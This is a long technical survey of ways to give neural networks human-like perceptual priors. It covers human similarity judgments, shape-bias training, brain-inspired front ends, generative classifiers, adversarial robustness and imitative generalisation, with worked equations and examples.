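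Harmonizing a vision transformer raised its agreement with people from 28.7% to 72.6% and its ImageNet accuracy by 4%. Accuracy also rose for VGG16 and ResNet-50, and slightly for EfficientNetB0. The researchers checked that the same training recipe without the human maps gave VGG16 and ResNet-50 their published accuracy, so the recipe is unlikely to explain the gains in these two networks. Unlike robust training, this prior did not reduce clean accuracy.

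A model can look at the same parts of a picture as people do and still use them differently. Fel and colleagues therefore showed 199 people pictures that revealed between 1% and 100% of the most important pixels. Viewers had 550 milliseconds to decide whether each picture contained an animal. The harmonized transformer's accuracy rose with the share of visible pixels much as people's did, although it had not been trained to do this. The ordinary transformer needed to see more of the picture. This is better evidence of a changed strategy than the map scores are, but the two tests overlap, because human importance maps also determined which pixels appeared first.

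### Choosing the odd one out

People's judgments of which pictures are alike show how they group objects, whatever part of the picture they look at. In the odd-one-out task, a participant sees three pictures and picks the one that least belongs. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, while most vision models pick the cat because they give more weight to background colour and texture.

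A model's answer comes from its representations. Let S_ij be the similarity of pictures i and j, usually the dot product of their vectors. The model treats the most similar pair as belonging together, and the third picture is the odd one out. To train on people's answers, researchers turn the similarities into probabilities:

p(i and j belong together) = exp(S_ij) / (sum of exp(S) over the three pairs)

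Suppose the similarity is 2 for fox and starfish, 1 for fox and cat, and 0 for cat and starfish. People answer that fox and cat belong together, and the model gives that answer a probability of 24%. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, 1.41. Raising the similarity of fox and cat to 3 raises the probability to 71% and lowers the loss to 0.35.

The main collection of such answers, THINGS, covers 1,854 everyday objects, with one picture of each. People often disagree about triplets such as a knife, a table and a candelabra, so even a perfect predictor would be right only about 67% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, tested many networks on these triplets and found almost no correlation (0.099) between ImageNet accuracy and agreement with people. Agreement depended heavily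 on the training data and objective, and little on architecture or size.

The same researchers then used people's answers to fit a linear transformation, a matrix W that replaces each vector x with Wx. This improved agreement on pictures not used in the fitting and on two other collections of similarity judgments. The best networks, most of them trained on pictures with text, reached 60% to 61.5%, whether they had seen 400 million or 6.6 billion pictures. More data of the same kind therefore seems unlikely to close the remaining gap.

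*Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) found that a transformation fitted only to human judgments made networks worse at other tasks. THINGS triplets mostly compare very different objects, so they contain little information about how to tell one tree from another. The paper's remedy, gLocal, minimises a combination of a global loss, which rewards agreement with people's choices, and a local loss, which keeps pictures close together if they were close in the original representation. The gLocal transformation agreed with people only marginally less than the one fitted to judgments alone, and it improved performance overall.

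### Spreading a small set of judgments

A linear transformation can reweight and combine a network's features but cannot create new ones. Retraining the whole network could, but Lampinen and Greff report that large models quickly overfit a few thousand pictures and forget other skills. A method called AligNet avoids this by using the human answers to build a teacher, which then labels far more pictures. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, describe the steps:

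1. Take a large image-text network, freeze it, and fit a linear transformation of its representation to the THINGS judgments. This raised its odd-one-out accuracy from 44.2% to 61.7%.
2. Use the transformed representation to sort ImageNet pictures into clusters, and draw ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another.
3. Record the probability that the teacher gives to each possible pair.
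4. Train a second network, the student, to give the same probabilities.

With q for the teacher's probabilities and p for the student's, the student minimises

KL( q ‖ p ) + λ · ‖θ − θ₀‖²

averaged over triplets. The second term keeps the weights θ close to their original values θ₀, which protects what the network had already learned.

To test the students, the researchers collected new judgments from 473 people on ImageNet pictures. Some triplets showed three very different objects, and others showed three pictures from the same category. The table shows how often two students matched the majority answer. ViT-B is a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels, and DINOv2 is a network trained on pictures without labels. The middle column gives results for students whose teacher had not learned from any human judgments.

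| Student and type of triplet | Original | Unadjusted teacher | Teacher fitted to human judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, different categories | 36.1% | 56.2% | 67.7% |
| ViT-B, same category | 46.0% | 57.0% | 60.0% |
| DINOv2, different categories | 57.4% | 49.4% | 68.6% |
| DINOv2, same category | 57.7% | 55.3% | 62.2% |

Individual people matched the majority of the others 61.9% of the time for different categories and 65.9% for the same category. Much of ViT-B's improvement came from copying a better network, since copying the unadjusted teacher accounts for 20 of the 32 points it gained on different categories. DINOv2 gives clearer evidence that the human judgments helped, because it got worse when it copied the unadjusted teacher but much better when it copied the fitted one.

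The students' uncertainty also became more like people's. For very different objects, its correlation with how long people took to answer rose from almost zero before training to about 0.5 afterwards. The original ViT-B had placed lizards near some plants and fruits with similar textures or colours, and training moved them closer to other animals. When the researchers asked people about triplets on which the fitted and unadjusted versions disagreed, every participant agreed more often with the fitted one.

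Accuracy on other tasks mostly improved. The students did better than the original networks in 32 of 40 comparisons with one labelled example per class. They also did better when the test pictures showed different subgroups from the training pictures, such as new breeds of dog.

### Similarity depends on context

All these methods give each picture one fixed position, but people's judgments of what is alike depend on context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with pictures of a horse-drawn cart, a dog and a canoe. The paper's context-free model treats the dog as the odd one out because the other two are vehicles. When people saw the three pictures alongside one of a deer, they picked the canoe as the odd one out.

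Their method lets the context picture c change how much each feature counts:

S_ij = x_i · A_c x_j

where a small network computes the matrix A_c from the representation of c. As a simplified case, describe each picture by two numbers, one for "animal" and one for "vehicle". The cart is (1, 1), the dog (1, 0) and the canoe (0, 1). With equal weights, the cart is as similar to the dog as to the canoe. If the deer doubles the weight on "animal" and halves the weight on "vehicle", the similarities become 2 and 0.5, and the canoe is the odd one out.

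Born and colleagues used about a million trials from an earlier experiment, in which people saw a central picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most similar to it. They turned each trial into triplets with the central picture as context. The AligNet version of DINOv2 predicted 57.7% of the resulting answers. A further fixed transformation raised this to 59.8%, and adding context raised it to 68.7%. Even the original DINOv2 reached 65.7% with context, more than the AligNet version did without it. A fixed representation therefore misses much of how people judge similarity, even if it fits their average answers well.

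Born and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in the data. Only one person answered each trial, and the conversion to triplets assumes that the two chosen pictures resemble each other, although participants compared them only with the central one. The study measured agreement with people but not accuracy at classifying objects.

### Labels that record doubt

Ordinary labels hide the fact that some pictures are ambiguous. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human Uncertainty Makes Classification More Robust*, collected about 50 answers for each of the 10,000 test pictures in CIFAR-10 and trained networks on the shares. If 70% of people see a cat and 30% a dog, the loss is

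−0.7 · log p(cat) − 0.3 · log p(dog)

If 70% of people label an image "cat" and the other 30% all choose one other label, a network that gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has the lowest possible cross-entropy loss, 0.61. A network that gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 and the other label 0.01 has a loss of 1.39, although it would have the lower loss of the two if the image had only the label "cat".

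Peterson and colleagues found that training on human judgments made networks' uncertainty more like people's, improved accuracy on other image collections and gave some protection against adversarial attacks. That last result predates AutoAttack, so it may partly reflect the weakness of the attacks used. AligNet applies the same idea to similarity judgments. Its teacher model learns from estimates of how likely people are to choose each pair, as well as from the choices they made.

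### Whether agreement with people brings robustness

Comparisons of existing networks show mixed benefits from similarity to people. *Alignment with Human Representations Supports Robust Few-Shot Learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) studied 491 vision models and found a U-shaped relation, in which the models most and least like people both learned new categories from a few examples better than the models in between. Similarity to people is therefore one way to learn from little data, but not the only one. Highly aligned models also coped better with difficult natural pictures and with changes in the kind of picture. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025), a workshop study of more than 100 models, found only a weak overall correlation between agreement with people or brains and accuracy under the deliberate attacks in AutoAttack, although some tests of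 how models respond to shape and texture predicted this accuracy well.

Such correlations do not show what would happen if a designer made a particular network more human, because the models also differ in size, data and training objective, any of which could affect both measures. When Fel and colleagues used the harmonizer to train networks for agreement with people, both accuracy and agreement rose, even though higher accuracy had gone with lower agreement among the most accurate of the 84 existing networks.

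A more direct test is to train a network on human judgments and measure its robustness before and after. AligNet raised accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that models tend to misclassify, by up to 9.5 percentage points. This is weak evidence about robust accuracy, because nobody searched for the most damaging change to each photograph. The gain also may not come from the human judgments alone, because the training procedure includes copying a stronger teacher model.

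Croce and colleagues attacked DreamSim, a distance fitted to people's similarity judgments, and found that small changes to the images removed nearly all of its agreement with people. A CLIP network that had robust training but was not trained on similarity judgments kept most of its agreement.

This makes sense because the judgments cover how photographs relate to one another, but not the slightly altered copies of each photograph. A network could match people's judgments about every photograph and still respond strongly to a pattern that hardly varies among the photographs. Robust training searches for such patterns, but it provides no information about which of two visible cues people would use. The two priors address different failures, so there is reason to combine them.

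### Agreement on one task and on others

If training on human judgments taught a network to see as people do, it should also agree with them on tasks it had not trained on. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2023) tested this with two games. In one, 91 people learned which of two cartoon dinosaurs would like each pictured object as a gift. The hidden rule depended on a single property, such as how metallic the object was, and every picture was new. In the other, 82 people learned to choose the more valuable of two objects.

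Demircan and colleagues fitted simple learning models to the representations of 86 networks and checked how well they predicted each choice people made in the games. Harmonized networks, gLocal and DreamSim did not predict people's choices consistently better than the same networks without human training, although the harmonized and gLocal versions learned the games better on average. Networks that agreed more with the ClickMe maps tended to agree less with people in the games (correlation −0.48). Demircan and colleagues suggest that matching people pixel by pixel may conflict with matching how they organise concepts.

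The kind of human judgment used in training also affects how well a model helps identify pictures from brain recordings. In *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain*, Rajabi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) used electrical activity recorded from the scalp to try to identify which of 200 pictures a person had seen for a tenth of a second. They trained a network to map the recordings into an image network's representation. Replacing DINOv2 with a version trained on DreamSim's judgments raised the success rate from 20.6% to 41.9%, while versions made with gLocal or the harmonizer did about as well as ordinary networks. Rajabi and colleagues attribute this to the data, because DreamSim's judgments capture resemblances that people notice at a glance and the other methods use judgments that take longer viewing. A designer who collects human judgments therefore has to choose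 which aspect of perception they should capture.

### Cost, coverage and disagreement

The 1,854 objects in THINGS form about a billion possible triplets, and its 4.7 million answers cover less than half a percent of them. Participants' time and the number of possible triplets are bigger obstacles to collecting more than payment is. In the AligNet tests, each participant received £7.70 for judging 330 triplets in a 45-minute session. At that rate, one human answer to each of the ten million training triplets would cost about £230,000 and take some 30,000 sessions. ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures form more than 10¹⁷ possible triplets.

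A teacher network can fill gaps in the human judgments only with its own predictions, which may be wrong. On a separate set of similarity ratings, AligNet clearly improved agreement about animals and cars but not about fruit, furniture or vegetables, which Muttenthaler and colleagues think are less common in THINGS. The teacher's errors become part of the student's prior, just as errors in a learned distance do.

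Averages can also hide real differences between people. The AligNet paper notes that judgments may vary systematically between individuals and cultures, and that human judgment has flaws a technical system should not copy.

Finally, a network can match the collected answers without changing how it decides. A linear transformation such as gLocal leaves the underlying network unchanged, so a feature that responds to an invisible texture still responds to it, though it may count for less. Gradient maps have a similar weakness, because they describe only the effects of tiny changes to each picture and can change even when the predictions do not. Ross and colleagues' digit test avoids this problem by breaking the link between the cue and the label, so a network that still relies on the cue gets the answer wrong.

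## Building the prior into data, architecture or objective

A designer can also build an assumption about human vision into the training pictures, a fixed part of the network or the training objective, without collecting human judgments. Much of this work concerns shape, because people name objects mainly by their shape, while ordinary networks rely on texture.

### Making texture uninformative

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, measured this difference with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Their score, called shape bias, is

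shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People scored 95.9% and an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 22.1%. The score is the percentage of shape answers among only those answers that match a picture's shape or texture. A model that answered by shape on 90 pictures, by texture on 10 and with some third category on 1,100 would therefore score 90%.

To make networks use shape, the researchers repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. Style transfer keeps an object's large outlines but replaces textures such as fur or metal with brushstrokes. Because the painting is random, the new texture does not predict the label. A ResNet-50 trained only on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%.

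The gain in shape bias came with a drop in accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, from 76.13% to 60.18%. Training on both kinds of picture brought accuracy back up to 74.59%, and a final round on ordinary pictures raised it to 76.72%, slightly above the original network's. That final round also makes texture predictive again, so the 81% shape bias does not carry over to the more accurate network.

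Training only on stylised pictures helped with almost every distortion that Geirhos and colleagues tried, including noise and contrast changes. Blur was the exception, possibly because paintings contain so much fine detail.

### Training on an infant's view

Newborns see a blurred, faint and nearly colourless world. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) assume that this poor early vision is useful because it makes a learner rely on overall shape before it can see fine detail. During training, they gradually change the images to match how human vision develops from birth to age 25. In one version, each pass through the data represents two months of life.

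Blur decreases and colour increases as training goes on, following curves fitted to measurements of people. For contrast, the program splits each picture into wave patterns of different widths and deletes those whose power is below

P · β · (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

where P is the power of the strongest pattern, C is contrast sensitivity at age t in months (from 0 to 1), and β and λ are settings. Take β = 0.0001 and λ = 100. When C is 0 at birth, the program deletes every pattern with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest one's power. By 200 months, if C has reached 0.9, the threshold is 20 times lower.

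Lu and colleagues chose three versions of the schedule on a small dataset, then used the same settings on 1.5 million pictures in 565 categories. The ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 62.99%. The version tuned for accuracy had a shape bias of 0.70 and a slightly higher accuracy of 65.03%. A balanced version reached a shape bias of 0.83 but lost 4.3 points of accuracy, and the version tuned for shape reached 0.90.

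Contrast had the largest effect on shape bias. The contrast schedule alone produced a shape bias of 0.73, compared with 0.41 for blur alone and 0.85 for blur, contrast and colour together. Lu and colleagues explain that strong wave patterns in an image carry the layout of an object, while weak ones carry mostly texture. Shape bias was lower when they shuffled the same levels of blur, contrast and colour in time, so the benefit depends partly on their order and not only on the variety of the pictures.

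The schedule also raised accuracy under the strongest PGD attack in the study from 11% to 39%, and took less than a quarter of the computing time of adversarial training. The accuracy gain is modest evidence of robustness because the attack was probably mild. It left an ordinary ImageNet network with 11% accuracy, whereas AutoAttack at 4/255 reduces such a network's accuracy to zero.

### A fixed model of visual cortex

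The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (Dapello, Marques and colleagues, 2020) compared 30 networks. Those whose activations better predicted the responses of 102 macaque V1 neurons were also more accurate under very small attacks (correlation 0.85). The correlation was still 0.73 without the three adversarially trained networks, which predicted the neurons best.

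They then replaced the first block of several networks with a fixed model of V1, on the assumption that a network with more brain-like early responses will learn less brittle features later on. The block works in three stages:

1. Filters respond to stripes of a particular direction, width and position. The researchers drew these properties from measurements of real neurons.
2. Half of the units, modelled on "simple cells", pass on only positive responses. The other half, modelled on "complex cells", combine two filters a quarter of a stripe cycle apart, so that their response depends less on exactly where the stripe lies.
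3. Each unit adds random noise with a variance equal to its response, as V1 neurons roughly do. A response of 4 gets noise with a standard deviation of 2.

These filters stay fixed while the rest of the network trains as usual. Averaged over attacks and common distortions, the ResNet-50 version beat the ordinary network by 18% and the best competing method by 3%, with little loss of clean accuracy. Adversarial training still did better against attacks alone. A competing network trained on stylised pictures and adversarial noise gained almost nothing against attacks, so a preference for shape does not by itself remove brittle patterns.

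The attacks in this study were small, with l-infinity limits of at most 1/255, and accuracy fell to zero as the researchers enlarged them. Random noise can also hide a network's weaknesses from an attacker, so Dapello and colleagues averaged ten gradients at every attack step. Much of the robustness remained when they switched the noise off during the attack, which suggests that training with noise had changed the later layers.

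Other researchers have since refined the front end. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) argues that the gain in robustness depends on the match with V1, not just on having fixed filters. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2024) adds a stage for the processing before signals reach the cortex.

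Making a network's first stage biologically realistic does not determine which features its later layers learn. Harrington and colleagues found that biologically inspired components made the network's representation of a video follow a straighter path in early layers, as human vision does, but did not reliably do so in later ones.

### Several resolutions at once

People recognise a dog whether it is near or far, sharp or blurred. In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan built this idea into a classifier that processes noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions and combines the answers of several layers. To fool the classifier, a change to the picture then has to mislead it at every resolution. They reported high robustness, but a later evaluation with attacks adapted to the design found much less. Another defence, k-winners-take-all, also looked strong until someone tested it with a suitable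 attack.

There is also little sign that multi-scale processing is enough to make a network's final representation more human. Harrington and colleagues tested CrossViT, a vision transformer that splits into separate branches partway through. One branch made videos straighter, which they suggest is due to its multi-scale representation, but the effect disappeared once the branches rejoined.

### Classifiers that account for the whole picture

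An ordinary classifier estimates p(y | x), the probability of a label y given a picture x. It can ignore anything that does not help to separate the classes. A generative classifier instead estimates p(x | y), how probable the whole picture is for each label, and chooses the label with the highest value of

p(x | y) · p(y)

The assumption is that people recognise an object partly by working out what would have produced the picture. A faint texture may separate two classes perfectly, but it explains very little of how a picture looks.

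In *Controversial stimuli*, a generative model with a separate network for each digit best predicted how 30 people rated images of digits. Giving an ordinary network the same ten-part structure did not help, which suggests that the generative model's advantage came from its objective.

That model does not scale to the small photographs of CIFAR-10, so Golan and colleagues used a joint energy model there. This is a classifier that also uses its scores to rate the picture as a whole. If f_y(x) is the score for class y, the model takes

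p(x) proportional to Σ over y of exp( f_y(x) )

If a two-class classifier gives one picture scores of 2 and 0 and another scores of 12 and 10, the class probabilities are 88% and 12% for both, because they depend only on the difference between the scores. But the model assigns the second picture a probability about 22,000 times higher. Ordinary training doesn't constrain the overall level of the scores, while joint training makes it reflect how much a picture resembles the training data.

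The joint energy model predicted the ratings of 60 people better than any other CIFAR-10 model. But its lead over adversarially trained networks was not statistically significant on the controversial images alone. It clearly outperformed them on natural photographs, though an ordinary network pretrained on ImageNet did even better there. The result is therefore weak evidence that a generative objective puts class boundaries where people do.

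### Turning image generators into classifiers

Large text-to-image models made it possible to try the idea on more realistic pictures. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, classified pictures with such models without training them for the task. With a diffusion model, the method adds noise to the picture and has the model remove it once for each class, guided by a prompt such as "A bad photo of a dog". The answer is the class with the smallest average of

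w · ‖x − x̂_y‖²

where x̂_y is the reconstruction for class y and w is a weight that depends on the amount of noise. The cost is speed, since a task with 1,000 classes needs reconstructions for 1,000 prompts.

Jaini and colleagues used 17 sets of distorted or unusual pictures in 16 categories. Besides shape bias and accuracy, they measured error consistency, which shows whether a model and a person fail on the same pictures. It is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement. If both are right 70% of the time, they would both succeed or both fail on 58% of pictures by chance. If they actually do so on 74%, the error consistency is (0.74 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.38.

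The table includes later results from *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026), which challenged the explanation for the generative models' high scores.

| Model | Shape bias | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 72% | 0.43 |
| Imagen, generative | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion, generative | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
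| Parti, generative | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 | 60% | 78% | 0.28 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, blurred pictures | 96% | 72% | 0.37 |

The three generative models had a human-like shape bias, but all were much worse than people at recognising rotated objects. Imagen also did badly on pictures that contained only fine detail.

Wolff and colleagues pointed out that the Imagen classifier first shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine texture. When they blurred the test pictures for OpenCLIP, an ordinary image-text model, its shape bias matched people's and its error consistency exceeded Imagen's, without any change to its weights. They added that people in these experiments saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, too briefly to take in much fine detail, so blurring may give the network roughly the same information they had.

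This shows that a model can get human-like scores on these tests without a generative objective. Shrinking the pictures is a less convincing explanation for Stable Diffusion's shape bias of 93%, because that model worked on pictures of 512 by 512 pixels. However, it compresses each picture into a code that may lose some detail.

### Varying only the objective

A fairer comparison keeps the architecture and data the same. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, trained joint energy models to maximise

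(1 − α) · log p(y | x) + α · r · log p(x)

where r keeps the two parts at a comparable scale. At α = 0 this is ordinary classification, and at α = 1 the model learns only what pictures look like.

Shape bias rose steadily with α, to nearly 0.7 in the best mixed models. Agreement with people was highest at intermediate values of α on all six tests, but the best value varied by test. It was about 0.3 for matching the parts of a picture that people find important, 0.5 for judging how glossy a surface looks, and 0.8 for reproducing people's uncertainty about ambiguous pictures.

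The purely generative model's failure on tests that involve naming objects is unsurprising, because at α = 1 it gets no training in the categories. It is more informative that some generative training worked better than none, with everything else equal. A designer still has to choose α, and no single value was best for every aspect of human vision.

### Do generative models know what looks natural?

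If a generative model has learned what pictures look like, it should assign low probability to unnatural ones. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (Fukiage, October 2026) tested 25 image and video generators against people's ratings. The main measure was each model's prediction error, which roughly increases as a picture becomes less probable under the model.

The error on single pictures correlated only weakly with the ratings, with median correlations between −0.20 and 0.24. This error depends heavily on how complex a picture is, so deleting a shadow, for example, can lower it even though the scene now looks wrong.

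Fukiage therefore compared pairs that differed in one respect. In one set, one picture of each pair showed a face with its eyes and mouth upside down. In another, one picture had the wrong shadow, reflection or light direction. The increase in error from the normal to the altered picture correlated with people's ratings, with a median of 0.75 for faces and 0.33 for lighting. The best models reached 0.84 and 0.64. The altered features had much less effect on the models when the whole face was upside down, as is true of people. But reflections of the wrong colour, which people found clearly unnatural, had hardly any effect on the models.

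These results favour using generative models for comparisons. A generative classifier already compares the error for different labels on the same picture, so the picture's complexity largely cancels out. However, judging naturalness is a different task from naming an object. The 25 models also differed in size, data and later training, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the objective.

### Beyond the norm ball

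Unlike robust training, a generative objective also constrains a network far from its training images. The probabilities of all possible pictures must add up to 1, so a model can make photographs more probable only by making other pictures less probable. The training algorithm for a joint energy model searches for pictures that the model rates as probable, lowers their rating and raises that of real photographs. If the search finds meaningless noise with a high rating, training lowers that rating, however far the noise is from any photograph.

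Reznik and colleagues suggest for similar reasons that generative objectives may constrain classification where robust training gives no guidance. But knowing that a picture is improbable does not determine its class. Suppose each picture is a single number, with cats spread around −1 and dogs around +1, both with a standard deviation of 1. A generative model correctly assigns the number 10 an extremely low probability for either animal. Yet the odds in favour of "dog" are still e²⁰ to 1, as they are for an ordinary classifier with the same boundary.

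This may matter for how researchers test such models. Participants in Golan and colleagues' experiments could answer that an image contained none of the classes, so models that recognise nonsense had an advantage. Participants in Reznik and colleagues' study had to choose between two labels, so only the position of the boundary between them mattered. It is unknown whether generative classifiers do better on this second test at the scale of ImageNet.

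### What the designer specifies by hand

| Method | Assumption | Specified by hand | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stylised pictures | Texture should not decide the label | The styles, and the share of stylised pictures | 16 points of accuracy when used alone |
| Developmental schedule | Poor early vision favours shape | Three curves of human development and three settings | About 4 points of accuracy for a shape bias of 0.83 |
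| Model of V1 | Early responses should resemble the brain's | Filters, cell types and noise | Fails under larger attacks |
| Several resolutions | An object keeps its name at every resolution | The resolutions and how to combine them | Much less robust than first reported |
| Generative objective | The label should help explain the whole picture | The kind of model, and the weight of the generative part | Slow classification or demanding training |

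The model of V1 requires the most detailed knowledge of vision but covers only the first stage of processing. A generative objective requires the least, because the model learns what pictures look like from the data, but it gives the designer the least control over which features determine the label.

Even a correct assumption can lead to a solution the designer did not intend. Training on stylised pictures builds in the assumption that shape matters, and the resulting networks score high on shape bias. Lu and colleagues tested such a network on scenes whose parts together form a larger, recognisable shape. It identified the shape in only 14.32% of them, compared with 8.71% for an ordinary network and 36.21% for one trained on the developmental schedule tuned for shape. The internal representation of the network trained on stylised pictures still grouped the test pictures mainly by scene.

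An experiment by Geirhos and colleagues suggests how this can happen. They trained networks that combine evidence from small patches but cannot use how the patches are arranged. The correct label was among the network's top five answers for 10.0% of stylised pictures when the patches were 9 by 9 pixels, and for 48.9% when they were 33 by 33. Style transfer removes the texture of fur but leaves the outline of an ear, so a network can learn to recognise pieces of outline without using their arrangement.

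## Supplying a human prior for language and abstract concepts

The 2019 proposal starts from changes to a picture that people don't notice. Text has few such changes, because a careful reader can see nearly any difference in wording. The designer of a language model therefore has to ask which changes leave the right answer unchanged, and that depends on the task. Changing "colour" to "color" should not affect whether a model judges a review to be favourable, but the spelling is useful evidence of where the writer learned English.

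Abstract concepts make the choice even harder. Suppose a model has to judge whether a statement is honest, and someone removes a true detail from the statement. Whether the model's judgment should change depends on what the listener needed to know, and people may disagree about that.

### Why a norm ball does not fit text

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The smallest change adds, deletes or replaces one token, but the number of such edits is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Deleting "no" from "The scan shows no tumour" reverses the diagnosis, while rewording the sentence as "Nothing on the scan suggests a tumour" changes most of the words but keeps the diagnosis the same. As with images, no limit ε on the number of edits can separate harmless changes from meaningful ones.

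The search for damaging changes is also harder. PGD depends on small steps, but an attacker cannot move a word partway towards another. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token sentence has about a million possible single-token replacements and nearly 500 billion two-token replacements. An attack can try only a tiny share of these, so its failure is weak evidence that no damaging change exists.

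### Robust training on embeddings and activations

One way around the search problem is to attack the numbers inside the model. A language model first turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, and vectors can change by small amounts. If e is the list of embeddings for a text, the objective becomes

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, e + δ, y) ]

PGD works here as it does for images, but the link to human perception is weaker. The altered vectors usually match no token, so nobody can read the altered text and judge whether its meaning survived. The distances between vectors also come from the model. *Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022) mentions, in another context, that "good" and "bad" may have similar embeddings because people use them in similar sentences. Robust training with a ball around "good" large enough to include "bad" would teach the model to ignore a difference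 that readers care about. The designer also has to fix the scale of the embeddings, because doubling every vector would halve the relative size of every allowed change.

Developers can apply the same method to activations in later layers, where a direction may correspond to something more abstract than a word. They often specify an outcome to prevent rather than which inputs should count as similar. They search for a change in the activations that makes the model give a forbidden answer, such as instructions for a crime, then train the model to refuse despite the change. This can address failures that no known prompt triggers. But a large change to the activations might amount to a different request, and nobody can read the changed activations to check.

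There is very little evidence on whether either method makes a language model's features more recognisable to people. In the closest result, *Robustness in Both Domains* reports that robust training of CLIP's text encoder made it easier to reconstruct a text from its vector by optimisation, the textual counterpart of inverting an image's representation. That test does not show whether individual features mean anything to a reader. A direct test would train the same language model with and without the attacks, then ask people who don't know which version they are seeing to identify what each feature responds to.

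### Asking people which explanation is plausible

Another approach asks people to judge whole explanations of the data instead of using small changes. It starts from a problem that *You Are What You Eat* (2025) also describes. Two networks can do equally well on the training data but compute their answers in different ways, and so behave differently on new inputs. Ordinary testing may not show which of the two a developer has.

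The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a remedy in *Learning the prior* (2020). A network trained on past cases with known answers (D) and applied to new cases of a different kind (D*) relies on what Christiano calls "a somewhat strange prior". Training may favour the network with the smallest weights or the easiest one to find, and neither preference resembles how a thoughtful person would form beliefs after studying D.

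If D were small, a person could study it and label some of the new cases, and a network could learn to imitate those labels. With billions of examples, nobody can. Christiano therefore adds a text z, which contains background assumptions, rules and estimates, and searches for the z that maximises

log P_H(z) + Σ over (x, y) in D of log P_H(y | x, z)

P_H(z) is how plausible people find z before seeing the data. P_H(y | x, z) is the probability they give to answer y for case x if they assume z is true. A person judges one case at a time, and a computer adds up the results across the dataset. The text z can also include uncertainty, for example by giving a range for how many people each patient infects in an epidemic.

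Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano at OpenAI, calls it imitative generalisation. Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, breaks the procedure into steps:

1. Ask people how plausible various texts z are, and how plausible various answers are if z is true. Train one model to predict each kind of judgment.
2. Use the two models to search for the z with the highest total score.
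3. As the search reaches new kinds of text, collect more judgments and retrain the models on them.
4. Give the best text, z*, to people, have them label a random sample of the new cases, and train a final model to imitate their labels.

In practice people would compare two texts or two answers, since few people can state the probability of a page of assumptions.

### The husky on the grass

In Barnes's example, every husky in a set of dog photographs happens to stand on snow, but the new photographs include huskies on grass. The labellers know what dogs are but have never learned the breeds. They could be told that a husky is a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog, or told to answer "husky" whenever the lower half of the picture is mostly white.

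Made-up numbers show how the score separates the two. Suppose there are 100 training pictures, half of them huskies. People who follow the wolf-like description give the correct label a probability of 0.96 on each picture. Those who follow the snow rule give it 0.99, because that rule is easier to apply. Before seeing any pictures, people rate the description's plausibility at 1 in 100 and the snow rule's at 1 in 100,000. The table adds a third instruction, to look for a faint pixel texture that predicts the breed perfectly but that nobody can see, so people who follow it can only guess.

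| Instruction z | log P_H(z) | Fit to 100 pictures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, fluffy and wolf-like | −4.6 | −4.1 | −8.7 |
| White in the lower half | −11.5 | −1.0 | −12.5 |
| Faint pixel texture | −11.5 | −69.3 | −80.8 |

The snow rule fits the training pictures best but still loses, because people find it implausible that the ground a dog stands on defines its breed. The texture loses because people cannot follow it as an instruction, so it does not help them label anything. People who use the winning description will label a husky on grass correctly, and the final model learns from those labels.

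The prior gives limited protection because it counts only once, while the snow rule's advantage in fit grows with each ordinary picture. At these rates, the snow rule would overtake the description at about 225 pictures. A single husky on grass in the training set would offset the snow rule's advantage on about 150 ordinary pictures, so varied data remain valuable even with a good prior. Barnes assumes that the two rules fit equally well, in which case any preference for the description is enough, however many pictures there are.

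### What the final model can still learn

The procedure chooses a sensible explanation, but the network that imitates people's labels is trained in the ordinary way. It could reproduce every label by using the faint texture, as long as the texture also predicts the breed in the new pictures. When a commenter asked whether an image classifier made this way would still be vulnerable to adversarial examples, Christiano answered that it would, for the same reason as existing classifiers.

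Imitative generalisation therefore supplies one part of a human prior by determining which labels the network learns for unfamiliar cases, and robust training supplies another by penalising some of the brittle ways of producing those labels. Christiano aimed to reduce the problem to one of robustness, which some form of adversarial training might then solve.

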